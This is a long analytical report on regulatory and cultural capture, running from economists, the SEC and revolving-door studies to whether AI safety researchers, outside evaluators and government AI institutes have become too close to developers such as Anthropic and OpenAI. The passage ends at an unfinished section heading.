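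Zingales's finding on citations rests on more data. Papers defending pay levels received about 78 more citations than other papers with the same number of downloads, and the average paper had 83. Papers that criticised pay levels were not cited less than the rest, so economists seem to have rewarded defences of pay levels without punishing criticism. He measures quality by downloads, which are only a rough guide to it, and he doesn't adjust for a paper's age, although older papers have had longer to collect citations.

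Of the papers with at least one author at a business school, 19 per cent defended executive pay and 16 per cent criticised it, compared with 8 per cent and 28 per cent of the other papers. Neither difference is statistically significant by the usual standard. When Zingales adjusts for the about ten papers co-written by Lucian Bebchuk, a law professor who is critical of executive pay, the difference in criticism shrinks by roughly two fifths.

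Zingales also used a survey of senior economists at leading American universities. Those who had served on a corporate board were four times as likely as the others to disagree that the typical chief executive is paid more than he or she contributes. They may have disagreed because they knew more about executives. Zingales replies that they reported being no more confident in their answers, but people who know a subject well are not always more confident about it.

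Selection could explain much of this. Business schools may attract or hire economists who already like business, and companies may invite sympathetic economists onto their boards. Zingales thinks this hardly matters, because business gets a friendly faculty either way, and ambitious economists will notice which opinions lead to better opportunities. His argument is fair for deciding how far to trust business schools as a group, but it doesn't show that contact with business changed anyone's opinion. It also doesn't show whether economists favor business because they admire executives or because they hope for consulting fees.

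His examples of access to data are more telling than his statistics. A payday lender invited one of his younger colleagues to run a study with it because she had written a favourable paper about payday loans. The company had no say over her conclusions, but an embarrassing result could have ended the collaboration. Louis Wells, a Harvard professor, used public sources to write a teaching case about a conflict over an Enron investment in India. Enron was unhappy with it, and an administrator suggested that Wells might prefer a case that a colleague was writing with Enron's cooperation. Harvard's rules required Enron to approve that case. Wells withdrew his own and taught a shortened version of his colleague's. He said it was richer in information and still met his teaching aims, so Enron's involvement had improved the material but also given the company some control over it.

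Even an economist with no interest in money has reasons to be accommodating. Zingales imagines two ways to deal with banks that are too big to fail. One is effective but costly to banks, and the other is cheaper for them but only partly effective. An economist who wants influence will propose the second, because if she proposed the first, people would dismiss it as unrealistic and stop inviting her to conferences.

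### Zingales's remedies

Several of Zingales's proposals concern journal editors, who can press a young author to soften a conclusion in the last round of revisions. He would let authors submit a paper to several journals at once and publish the signed rejection letters they receive. He would also pay editors more but bar them from outside work other than teaching during their term and for two years afterward.

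For research that uses company data, Zingales wants researchers to disclose their agreement with the company and the number of related studies they ran but never published. He compares the second requirement to reporting how many times a coin was flipped. If researchers publish only the tails, readers can still work out the number of heads if they know the total number of flips. He also wants more public data. The theory of efficient markets, which the finance industry did not welcome, emerged at about the time a Chicago research centre opened its share price data to all researchers. He discloses that the same centre funds his work.

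He would also require economists to disclose their testimony as expert witnesses, and have a professional association or campaign group publicly shame those who abandon their principles for money. He thinks universities should hire people from varied backgrounds, including some whom industry would find hard to employ. He expects economists who write for the general public, such as Joseph Stiglitz, to be harder to capture. But his later example of a badly mistaken paper commissioned by an interested company is one that Stiglitz co-wrote for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2002. It estimated the chance of a severe shock at less than one in 500,000.

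Zingales has not tested any of these remedies. He considers awareness the most important. He recalls a European Central Bank official who tried every day to correct for the self-interest of the traders he spoke to, but did not know whether he fully succeeded.

### The Goldman Sachs emails

Researchers almost never see what officials write to one another while deciding a case. In 2016, however, the reporter Jesse Eisinger published internal emails from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in ProPublica's *Why Haven't Bankers Been Punished?* James Kidney, a retired SEC lawyer, had given him the emails.

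The emails concern Abacus, an investment that Goldman Sachs created at the request of a hedge fund, Paulson & Co., which wanted to bet on a fall in house prices. Goldman sold the other side of the bet to a German bank without telling it that Paulson had influenced which mortgage bonds went into the deal. The SEC's staff planned to charge Goldman and one mid-level trader, Fabrice Tourre. Kidney also wanted to charge Tourre's superior and the hedge fund. Goldman and Paulson deny that the deal was fraudulent.

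Reid Muoio, who led the team, opposed a wider case. He told colleagues that he disliked the damage their lawsuits did to people's lives, and that most defendants were "good people who have done one bad thing". Kidney later warned a senior official against adopting the thinking of the people who designed such deals. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) calls Muoio's email a "smoking gun". Kwak thinks Muoio went easy on the bankers because he saw them as people like himself, and that Muoio's colleagues wanted to feel part of a sophisticated club even if they didn't want jobs on Wall Street.

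The rest of the correspondence makes this less clear. Muoio was writing about SEC defendants in general, and Kidney replied that he fully agreed that lawsuits could be devastating and that the agency had too often sued "little guys" on weak evidence. Muoio also had legal reasons to keep the case narrow, since the staff had misleading statements from Tourre but not from his superiors or from Paulson, and he feared that a broader theory of fraud would endanger a solid case. He told ProPublica that he had never worked in finance and had brought major cases against banks. The narrow case succeeded. Goldman paid $550 million, and a jury found Tourre liable. Kwak concedes that he can't judge whether the SEC could have won a broader one.

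Kidney says that the big banks had captured the SEC, but he describes officials growing timid after criticism from their bosses, Congress and the industry, which is a different mechanism from friendship or admiration. The emails show that sympathy for defendants was present when the SEC chose whom to charge, but they can't show that it changed the choice.

### The revolving door

Most research on capture uses data on people's jobs, because employment records are easier to obtain than evidence of friendship. The results conflict, partly because an official who hopes for a job may either be lenient to please a potential employer or try to impress one with toughness and skill.

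The strongest evidence for leniency comes from Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, who studied the records of 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021. American law bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave, but only if their salary exceeds a threshold ($172,400 in 2021). In 33 agencies, unusually many employees earned just below it. The researchers estimate that about half the staff in these agencies respond to the rule and give up $6,400 in pay on average to avoid it. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and the clustering there began only in 2014. Once the restriction applied, SEC lawyers above the threshold became more active in enforcement, presumably because their private-sector prospects had worsened.

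This is good evidence of material capture. The lawyers above the threshold presumably had much the same friends and outlook in 2014 as in 2013, so culture can't easily explain why their behaviour changed. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also report that agencies with this clustering impose fewer rules and less paperwork, but those agencies differ from others in many ways.

Other researchers have found that officials who later moved to industry had been unusually tough. Chicago Booth reports that SEC lawyers who left for private law firms had won harsher settlements than their colleagues, and that bank regulators were tougher shortly before they left. Ed deHaan, who co-wrote the study of SEC lawyers, acknowledges that the lawyers who left may have picked the easiest cases. By contrast, Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted 10 to 16 per cent more patents to companies that later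 hired them.

A study of credit analysts by Elisabeth Kempf suggests how both results could be right. Analysts who left for investment banks had been more accurate than their peers overall, but less accurate about the banks they later joined. The second finding rests on few cases, but it would mean that someone can be rigorous in most of their work and less so about a prospective employer.

In *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, Dwidar and Thomas came closer to testing whether personal connections help lobbyists influence officials. They collected 1,849 comments that 50 interest groups had submitted on proposed federal rules between 2000 and 2016, and used plagiarism software to measure how much of each comment's wording appeared in the final rule. Of the groups' 749 lobbyists, 418 had worked in the federal government. Groups that employed more of these former government employees did not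 get a larger share of their wording into the final rules, even when the researchers looked only at lobbyists who had worked in federal agencies.

That counts somewhat against the relationships part of Kwak's theory, but the test would miss much of the influence relationships might have. Only 49 of the lobbyists had come from agencies, and many of the rest had worked in Congress, where they had less chance to befriend the officials who write rules. Dwidar and Thomas also suggest that former officials may influence rules in private conversations before an agency publishes a draft.

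### Environmental advocates who join companies

All of these officials worked for the state or oversaw someone else's business. A safety researcher who joins an AI developer is more like an advocate who takes a job inside the industry they criticise. In *The New Revolving Door*, Vandenbergh, Gilligan and Feuerman (2020) looked for such advocates at large American companies by searching company websites and LinkedIn for managers responsible for environmental matters and checking whether any had worked for an environmental group.

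They found at least one at 6 per cent of large corporations, 15 per cent of large investment managers and 29 per cent of large private equity firms. These percentages come from small numbers. The researchers could find information on only 14 private equity firms, so 29 per cent means four firms. One of the managers, Jackie Roberts, spent seventeen years at the Environmental Defense Fund before becoming chief sustainability officer at the Carlyle Group.

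Vandenbergh and colleagues argue that such moves may reverse the usual worry about the revolving door, because an environmentalist who becomes a manager may bring her values into the company and make it greener. A safety researcher might join a developer with much the same hope. But Vandenbergh and colleagues counted moves and did not measure whether the companies polluted less afterwards or whether the advocates changed their views. A company might hire an environmentalist for her reputation and leave its business unchanged. The study also doesn't cover the colleagues who stayed behind, some of whom may now criticise companies more gently because they hope for a similar job.

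### What could apply to AI

Some of these results depend on legal rules that have no equivalent for AI evaluators. Evaluators have no counterpart to the federal salary threshold, so nobody can repeat that test on them, and the size of the effect among civil servants can't be used to estimate its size among researchers. The study of lobbyists could apply to agencies writing rules for AI, but not to evaluators testing a model, because they don't publish a draft for developers to comment on.

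Dependence on access applies much better to AI safety researchers, because neither side needs legal authority for it to arise. An evaluator who needs a developer's permission to study its next model is in nearly the same position as the economist working with the payday lender. Zingales's disclosure rules would also suit evaluators, who could publish the terms of their access and how many of their assessments remain unpublished.

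The Florida result on familiarity may also apply to AI evaluators. A state can send a restaurant a new inspector without the owner's agreement, but AI developers mostly choose which evaluators to admit, so they can keep inviting the ones they know.

Professional identity is the most doubtful case. Veltrop and de Haan expected it to protect supervisors from capture because supervisors and bankers are in many ways rival groups. In AI, a developer's safety staff and the outsiders who evaluate their work may all think of themselves as safety researchers. An outside evaluator with a strong professional identity might hold the developer to a higher standard, or might trust its staff more readily because they belong to the same profession.

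## Can people who regulate nothing be captured?

Economists built capture theory around officials who can grant a licence or fix a price. Most AI safety researchers can do neither. If one of them goes easy on a developer, no law changes and no agency fails. The idea can still apply to them, but only where other people rely on them for independent judgement, and the extent of that reliance varies greatly between groups.

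In Wei and colleagues' framework, capture is "indirect" when an industry influences academics, think tanks, journalists or auditors, who then influence policymakers. It counts as capture only if the resulting policy is worse for the public. Under this definition, a researcher whom officials ignore can't be captured, however sympathetic to a developer she has become. This leaves out a lot of what safety researchers do. An evaluator's report can help a company decide to release a model, or reassure its customers, even if no official reads it.

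### What does a researcher owe the public?

A bank supervisor who favours banks fails in a legal duty. A critic who calls a researcher captured has to name some other duty. Anyone who publishes findings has an obvious duty to report them honestly, including results that hurt the developer. People who call themselves outside evaluators also have a duty to test independently, because readers will take that description to mean that the developer did not choose the result. An adviser to government has a duty to give ministers her own view of what is best for the public, even if she expects the companies to reject it.

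These duties all come from what the researcher has led others to expect, and in one respect they make it easier to check for capture. To argue that a regulator was captured, a critic has to say what the public interest was, and the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. A critic of an evaluator can compare the report with the test results without first deciding how much risk society should accept. That comparison is much harder if the evaluator left out an awkward test.

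### Which groups does the idea fit?

Staff of government AI institutes are the closest match to Kwak's bank regulators. They are public servants, and ministers rely on their tests even though the institutes depend on developers for access. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, companies such as Scale AI set, or helped to set, many safety validation standards in the British and American institutes. Joint work on a standard creates the regular contact that Kwak worried about, though it doesn't show that the standard is weak.

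None of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance. But the interviews took place in January and February 2024, when both institutes were very new, so they are poor evidence about the institutes' staff today.

The idea fits outside evaluators nearly as well. Their value lies mostly in their skill and independence, and a reader who doubts their independence has little reason to prefer their report to the developer's own. Wei and colleagues class auditors as private regulators and say they are vulnerable to cultural capture, but their evidence is thin. It consists of an interviewee's remark that auditors attend and speak at the same events as people from the industry. The idea will fit auditors better once Illinois's compulsory audits begin.

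Grantmakers give away private money, so they owe the public less than regulators do. But they help decide which questions researchers study. A grantmaker close to a developer could do harm even if every researcher it funded reported honestly, because a project that would have embarrassed the developer might never start. This kind of harm would be among the hardest to detect.

Advocacy groups do not claim to be neutral. A campaigner who drops a demand because her friends at a developer find it unreasonable lets down her supporters, but nobody was relying on her for an impartial judgment.

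The idea of capture fits developers' own employees least well. "Conflict of interest" already describes their position, and because everyone knows who pays them, readers can discount what they say. The main exception is staff who judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Like compliance officers in a bank, they are supposed to be able to say no, and colleagues and directors rely on them to do it.

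Employees who work on policy raise a different problem, because they can put officials at risk of capture. Their job overlaps with lobbying, but officials who know them from the safety community may treat them as disinterested experts.

### Does the developer have to intend it?

Carpenter and Moss count influence as capture only if the industry intended it. Scholars who write about AI are less consistent about requiring intent. Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), whose abstract Longterm Wiki reproduces, describes powerful organisations using regulations "to unjustly enrich themselves", which suggests intent. Wei and colleagues also write of companies seeking an outcome, but they call cultural capture "less clear-cut" because a company may create social ties or just take advantage of existing ones.

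Whether intent should matter depends on the purpose of the accusation. A critic who blames a developer ought to show that it did something blameworthy. But unintended drift in an evaluator's views is enough reason to trust their report less, because a report softened by friendship misleads readers just as badly when nobody planned the friendship.

Without the condition of intent, though, any evaluator who has friends at a company and makes one mistake in its favour starts to look captured. A critic who doesn't want to prove intent should therefore give better evidence that the evaluator's judgement changed.

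A developer can also deliberately influence a debate without changing anyone's judgement. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already sincerely agree with them, instead of paying others to change their minds. A company might give a sympathetic academic a professorship or a seat on an advisory board. Her views stay the same, but more people hear them. Such selection can tilt a whole debate even though every participant is sincere.

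### Who influenced whom?

The banking industry existed long before the officials in Kwak's account began supervising it. In AI, some of the people who worried about the technology later founded the companies developing it. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and he co-founded OpenAI that December. Dario Amodei co-wrote a widely read list of AI safety problems in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

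*Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests judging people's motives by what they said in public before they stood to profit, and by whether their statements changed sharply once they did. Altman and Amodei both expressed concern about AI before they had an AI company to promote, so they probably didn't invent the danger for commercial reasons, though this doesn't show how well either has handled it since.

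If safety advocates helped shape the developers, some of the agreement between the two groups reflects the advocates' influence on the companies. And if a researcher held a view before a developer existed, it is hard to say that her view has shifted toward the developer's.

But coming first does not protect her. If her friends founded the company, she shares an identity with it from the start, and it doesn't need to win her over. She may even see it as her community's project. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had a similar problem because Congress created it to build up the national banks it supervised.

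The company can also change while her loyalty stays the same. Suppose it raises billions of dollars, comes under pressure from competitors and gradually comes to accept greater risks. If she accepts them too because she still trusts the people who run it, then the company is now influencing her, the reverse of what happened when it was founded. This can happen regardless of who worried about the risks first.

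### Studies of capture in AI

The interviews by Wei and colleagues are the most direct attempt to find out how AI companies influence policy. The concern about status that came up in seven of them was mainly about politicians, who may defer to technical experts or want to be seen with "the cool tech CEO", so it is not evidence about safety researchers. Most interviewees didn't believe that industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues approached nobody who worked for a company developing general-purpose models, so the interviews record only outsiders' impressions.

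Academic capture, which experts named in 10 of the 17 interviews, is closer to this report's subject. Interviewees said companies fund university laboratories and supply computing power that universities can't afford, which steers academics toward research useful to the companies. These ties are material, although they may lead to shared beliefs.

Abeba Birhane and her colleagues at the AI Accountability Lab identified 27 patterns of capture, ranging from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing", a show of ethics without meaningful action. None of the patterns is shared identity, status or friendship. This may be partly because the team tested its list on news articles, and journalists can report a donation or a new job more easily than a friendship.

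Two members of the team read each of the 100 articles separately. They picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. If trained readers disagree this often about conduct that reached the newspapers, a count of cultural capture would be even less reliable. The team says it did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

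In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine how companies use safety work to influence the law. A developer can present model testing as rigorous but immature, then argue that governments should wait and rely on voluntary commitments in the meantime. For example, Anthropic responded to a proposed California law in 2024 by citing the immaturity of evaluation science as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early".

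Yew and Judge are concerned with framing, or what a description emphasises and leaves out. An evaluator could therefore do scrupulous work, with her judgement intact, and still help a company avoid binding rules. They do not argue that the tests are useless or that companies are necessarily insincere. Both list an affiliation with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety centre at Berkeley, so this criticism comes partly from within the field.

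Officials also receive evidence directly, through public comments on proposed policies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 American policy proposals and requests for information related to AI. For comments of a given length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the fear that companies overwhelm officials with technical material through comments alone, though it can't rule out influence in private meetings. It also means the independence of outside researchers matters more, since officials who read the comments get much of their research from people outside industry.

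### Three accusations

People who complain about capture in AI may mean that developers have captured safety researchers, that developers are using researchers' fears to capture the government, or that the safety movement has captured the government. Captured researchers would be lenient toward developers. A developer that had captured the government would get laws that hurt its rivals. A government captured by the safety movement would pass laws that developers dislike. Evidence for one of these accusations can therefore be evidence against another.

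The main reply to the claim that developers capture researchers is that ties do not reliably produce agreement. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a small circle of people at an academic conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share had. These people had kept criticising corporate influence despite the connection, though their number could also be taken as a sign of how far the company's reach extends. It is unclear from the anecdote whether they were as critical of DeepMind as of other companies.

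**Developers capture the state.** In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was harming startups. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had prompted the attack, called it "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

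A week later, Amodei (2025) gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had supported, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers.

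This is a good answer on behalf of small startups, but customers are different from competitors. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors have to do it too. Anthropic had published its own safety policy since 2023, so a duty to publish one would add little to what it already did. These facts are also consistent with Anthropic sincerely thinking that everyone should publish one.

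Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after he had left the White House. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Kahn also points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison is loose, because opening a restaurant doesn't require billions of dollars' worth of computing power. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues made a similar point against Sacks's theory, saying that regulatory barriers hardly matter to newcomers who already face billion-dollar training costs.

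Some of the evidence against Sacks comes from people who share his dislike of regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, partly for fear of capture, but says that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. In the articles that the AI Accountability Lab studied, the most common argument used to justify industry influence was that regulation stifles innovation, which is the opposite of stirring up fear to get more regulation.

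Opponents of regulation have interests too. *Reverse Regulatory Capture* describes companies that allege capture to block rules they would find expensive, and recommends equal suspicion of both sides. Sacks is a venture capitalist, but his interests don't make his argument wrong, just as Anthropic's interests don't make Amodei's wrong.

Sacks's accusation could be true even if nobody had captured the researchers. If Anthropic did want to frighten governments into protecting it, sincere researchers who had never met its staff would be at least as useful to it as captured ones. This is why the R Street Institute can warn about capture while describing safety advocates as sincere "Baptists".

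Wang's article in the Stanford Review makes a version of the charge that the safety movement captures the government. An ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), gives the charge a more scholarly basis. Ahmed and colleagues found a small, close-knit community that had its own jargon, relied heavily on trust and reputation, and had an outsized influence on policy. They also saw a risk that its members would all come to think alike.

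Influence becomes capture only if the public loses by it, and the public seems to want more regulation of AI. The AI Accountability Lab cites a British survey in which 72 per cent of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. Public support doesn't prove that a policy is wise, but it makes it harder to claim that a small movement imposed the policy on everyone else. Politicians can also vote as the movement would like without having been persuaded by it. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and probably few of those senators got their opinion from AI safety researchers.

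The AI Now Institute thinks the movement's success in Washington and London mostly helped the industry. It says that philanthropists and governments took up the fear of existential risk, which brought officials closer to the technology companies, and that most of the resulting safety measures were voluntary and led by industry. If so, safety advocates may have gotten governments to pay attention to them without gaining control of policy.

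## How close are safety researchers to the developers?

Kwak expected cultural capture to be strongest where the people who check an industry resemble its staff, look up to them and mix with them socially. Many AI safety researchers do all three. It is hard to say how many, because most of the evidence is about individual careers and friendships, and the few counts come mainly from people with a stake in the answer.

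Much of the reporting is by Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Its article on the field's insularity discloses the funding and criticises the circle around that funder, which makes the criticism easier to believe. The article is more reassuring when it says that people generally seem to handle conflicting loyalties in good faith, but this is based on what insiders told its reporter.

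### Identity

Alignment research began largely outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and Transformer reports that many of today's prominent researchers credit his essays or his *Harry Potter* fan fiction with drawing them into the field. They still do much of their arguing on LessWrong. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, admits people whom existing members trust, and doing alignment research for a living isn't enough to get in. Until recently, most academics considered the subject very fringe. Developers' safety staff and outside evaluators both came from this small community, so they often identified with the same group before going to work for different employers.

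Newcomers now tend to enter the field through training programmes. One of the best known is MATS, a twelve-week fellowship based in Berkeley and London, which had 446 fellows in four years, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. Its mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as the British AI Security Institute, METR, Redwood Research and the evaluator Apollo Research. A future evaluator may therefore be trained by an employee of a company she will later assess. A MATS cohort may build trust much as the Swiss army's training platoons did, but nobody seems to have tested whether former fellows are more lenient towards one another's employers.

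About 80 per cent of MATS alumni work in AI safety or security, and around 10 per cent have helped found safety start-ups such as Apollo. Joseph Bloom, an alumnus, became head of model transparency at the British institute. It is much less clear how many alumni went to developers. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, lists as an open question which programmes feed into companies such as Anthropic and DeepMind. It found that about a fifth of the alumni had taken part in more than one fellowship, so the programmes share participants as well as mentors.

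MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, and 123 replied. The results link 50 to 100 per cent of the respondents in each cohort to a "frontier lab". But most of the same people are also listed as working for AI safety organisations, so these percentages don't show the share employed by developers. In an earlier survey, reported in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three alumni said they were working on making AI more capable. Two described jobs at Anthropic in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

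The alumni's answers about what they gained from the programme are more useful. Thirty-two mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. If the mentor works for a developer, the fellow owes part of her career to someone at a company she may later have to criticise.

Effective altruism is the other shared identity, and Anthropic's leaders have played it down. In 2025 Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told *Wired* that she was no expert on effective altruism, didn't "identify with that terminology" and thought the term was a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that it was "not a theme of the organization".

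Critics within the movement called this evasive, and they had plenty of evidence. Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. Her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the movement's best-known giving pledge, and Askell was the 67th. The chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can in theory exercise significant control over Anthropic.

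An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist partly defended the company. The employee thought the movement had far more influence on Anthropic than on almost any other large company, and far less than on the movement's own organisations. The employee added that journalists can make anyone look bad by picking out quotations, and that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from effective altruists. But the employee agreed that the company should be less evasive about its links to effective altruism.

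The critics have the stronger argument about candour. Each remark may be defensible as a statement about the speaker's own identity or the company's culture, but together they would mislead an outsider about how closely Anthropic and the movement are connected. The quarrel also shows that shared identity doesn't always make people lenient. The critics took offence because they thought of Anthropic's leaders as their own people, and one of them said the evasion had made Anthropic harder to trust when the stakes are higher.

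### Status

Developers control the models that safety researchers most want to study. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models, and that work done without access can feel less relevant. But access varies within the companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do. Part of the attraction of working in industry must then be prestige, since these employees lack the inside knowledge that would justify deferring to them.

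Anthropic seems to attract safety researchers more strongly than other developers do. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, once listed from memory 30 Anthropic employees who had previously worked full-time on safety elsewhere. Twenty-one had spent several years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the other nine came from universities or non-profits. She expected about two of the names to be wrong, and thought there were probably a similar number of others she was less sure about. One critic of Anthropic, working from private spreadsheets, estimated that it employs around 55 per cent of the safety talent in effective altruism. That figure is weighted by the critic's own view of each person's talent, and at least one other researcher doubted it. Barnes's list is better evidence because anyone can check the names.

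Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith thought this concentration might encourage groupthink, create unhealthy competition for status and make people less willing to speak out against Anthropic in particular. He joined anyway because he thought he could do more good working on Claude's character there than he could elsewhere.

His account is useful because he wrote down his disagreements with Anthropic before he started work there in November 2025. He believed he was substantially more worried than the company's typical employee or leader about AI systems escaping human control. He thought he would probably push harder for regulation, and he held that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. Readers can compare his later writing with that statement, though it is an imperfect baseline because he showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before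 publishing it. He had also chosen Anthropic partly because he felt better about its attitude to safety than about its competitors', so his choice of employer had already narrowed the gap between his views and those of his new colleagues.

Carlsmith expected some pressure on his judgement. He described people as "quite epistemically permeable", meaning they tend to absorb the beliefs of those around them, and thought the company might be an echo chamber. He planned to stay in touch with people who saw things differently. He would not promise to keep his opinions from moving towards his colleagues', because he had no strong reason to distrust whatever he might conclude later. This is reasonable, but if his views did change, an outsider couldn't tell from that alone whether he had learned something or just adapted. He also negotiated the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval,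 except about his own work there, but acknowledged that social pressure could still restrain him.

In the discussion that followed, others pressed him about holding shares in the company. An Anthropic employee replied that shares had very little effect on their own judgement compared with their social environment, a stable and high-status job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the appeal of being in the know. Someone else relayed the argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing is more compromising than owning shares, and added that this applies to pessimists about AI too.

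The employee's list is close to Kwak's theory, and first-hand accounts like this from inside a developer are unusual. But it is only one person's introspection. Another participant pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them, so the employee may be wrong about each influence's share. It is also less embarrassing to admit being swayed by friends than by money.

Outside evaluators can also have access to developers' confidential information, which limits what they can say publicly. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes an extract from METR's rules for staff, who may comment on developers only on the basis of public information. They may say that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, but except in official communications, they should avoid sweeping comparisons, such as saying that no company is close to a certain capability.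 The rules protect secrets that METR needs to see for its work. They also make it harder for outsiders to tell why an evaluator thinks well or badly of a company, since the evaluator can't discuss a confidential fact even if it was decisive.

Critics say that developers' leaders also have intellectual authority. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, to the "sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". The academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave more ordinary reasons for its spread in universities: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza.

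### Relationships

AI safety research is concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without several close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a developer. In effective altruist and rationalist circles, some researchers live with and date only one another. London is home to Google DeepMind and the British institute, and *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that the fellows visited Google DeepMind's offices there. The cashiers Kwak studied responded to colleagues they would see again. In cities like these, a researcher can also expect to see the people she criticises again soon.

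Karnofsky's career connects a major funder with two developers. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, report that he sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable. He was once Dario Amodei's roommate, and he and Daniela Amodei lived with Dario while the couple were engaged. These ties matter because the policy is supposed to constrain a company that his wife and brother-in-law run. The ties were widely known in the field, and Karnofsky had written about the dangers of AI for years before he took the job, so his convictions as well as his friendship and marriage would have led him to Anthropic.

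Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. By late 2025, according to Transformer, he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and his spouse was a senior AI adviser at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became director of the same institute in April 2026 and was out within a week. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language article, cites *Washington Post* sources who said that officials pushed him out because of his time at Anthropic, with which the Trump administration was then in conflict. His successor resigned after about three months.

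The institute may have bigger problems than its staff's friendships with developers. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says that officials had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office and that the institute had stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that its findings could be softened to please the technology industry. This influence would come through politicians, so it could happen even if no one on the staff had a friend at a developer. The institute also receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, so it will probably have to take more of what companies tell it on trust.

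A rough count of where METR's staff came from appeared in an online argument about whether METR was using up too much of the field's talent. One participant named 14 employees with a history in AI safety, in many cases going back years. Only two had worked with a developer, both at OpenAI and one as a part-time contractor. Four had worked for grantmakers, including Open Philanthropy and Longview, and most of the rest came from university groups or non-profits. The participant was replying to Barnes, who had said that only two or three of METR's staff worked full-time on technical safety research before joining. Barnes then explained that she had been counting a narrower kind of work.

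The list is probably incomplete, because it covers only people the participant recognised, and Transformer reports that several METR researchers came from developers. But it suggests that a study of the revolving door between developers and evaluators would miss most of METR's ties, because METR's staff mainly belong to the same community as the developers' safety teams and comparatively few seem to have had the same employer.

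METR also has regular working contact with the companies. By its own account, it has carried out trial assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and uses free access to their models. For 2026, up to early November, METR's *Updates* lists six assessments of Anthropic's models, safeguards or risk reports, but only two of OpenAI's and none of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic may have been more willing to let METR in. That would be to its credit, but it would also mean that METR's staff have had the most practice working with Anthropic's staff. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR says it never meant to claim that it had audited anyone, and that how much of this work it takes on depends partly on whether developers are keen to have it.

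### The case for a close-knit field

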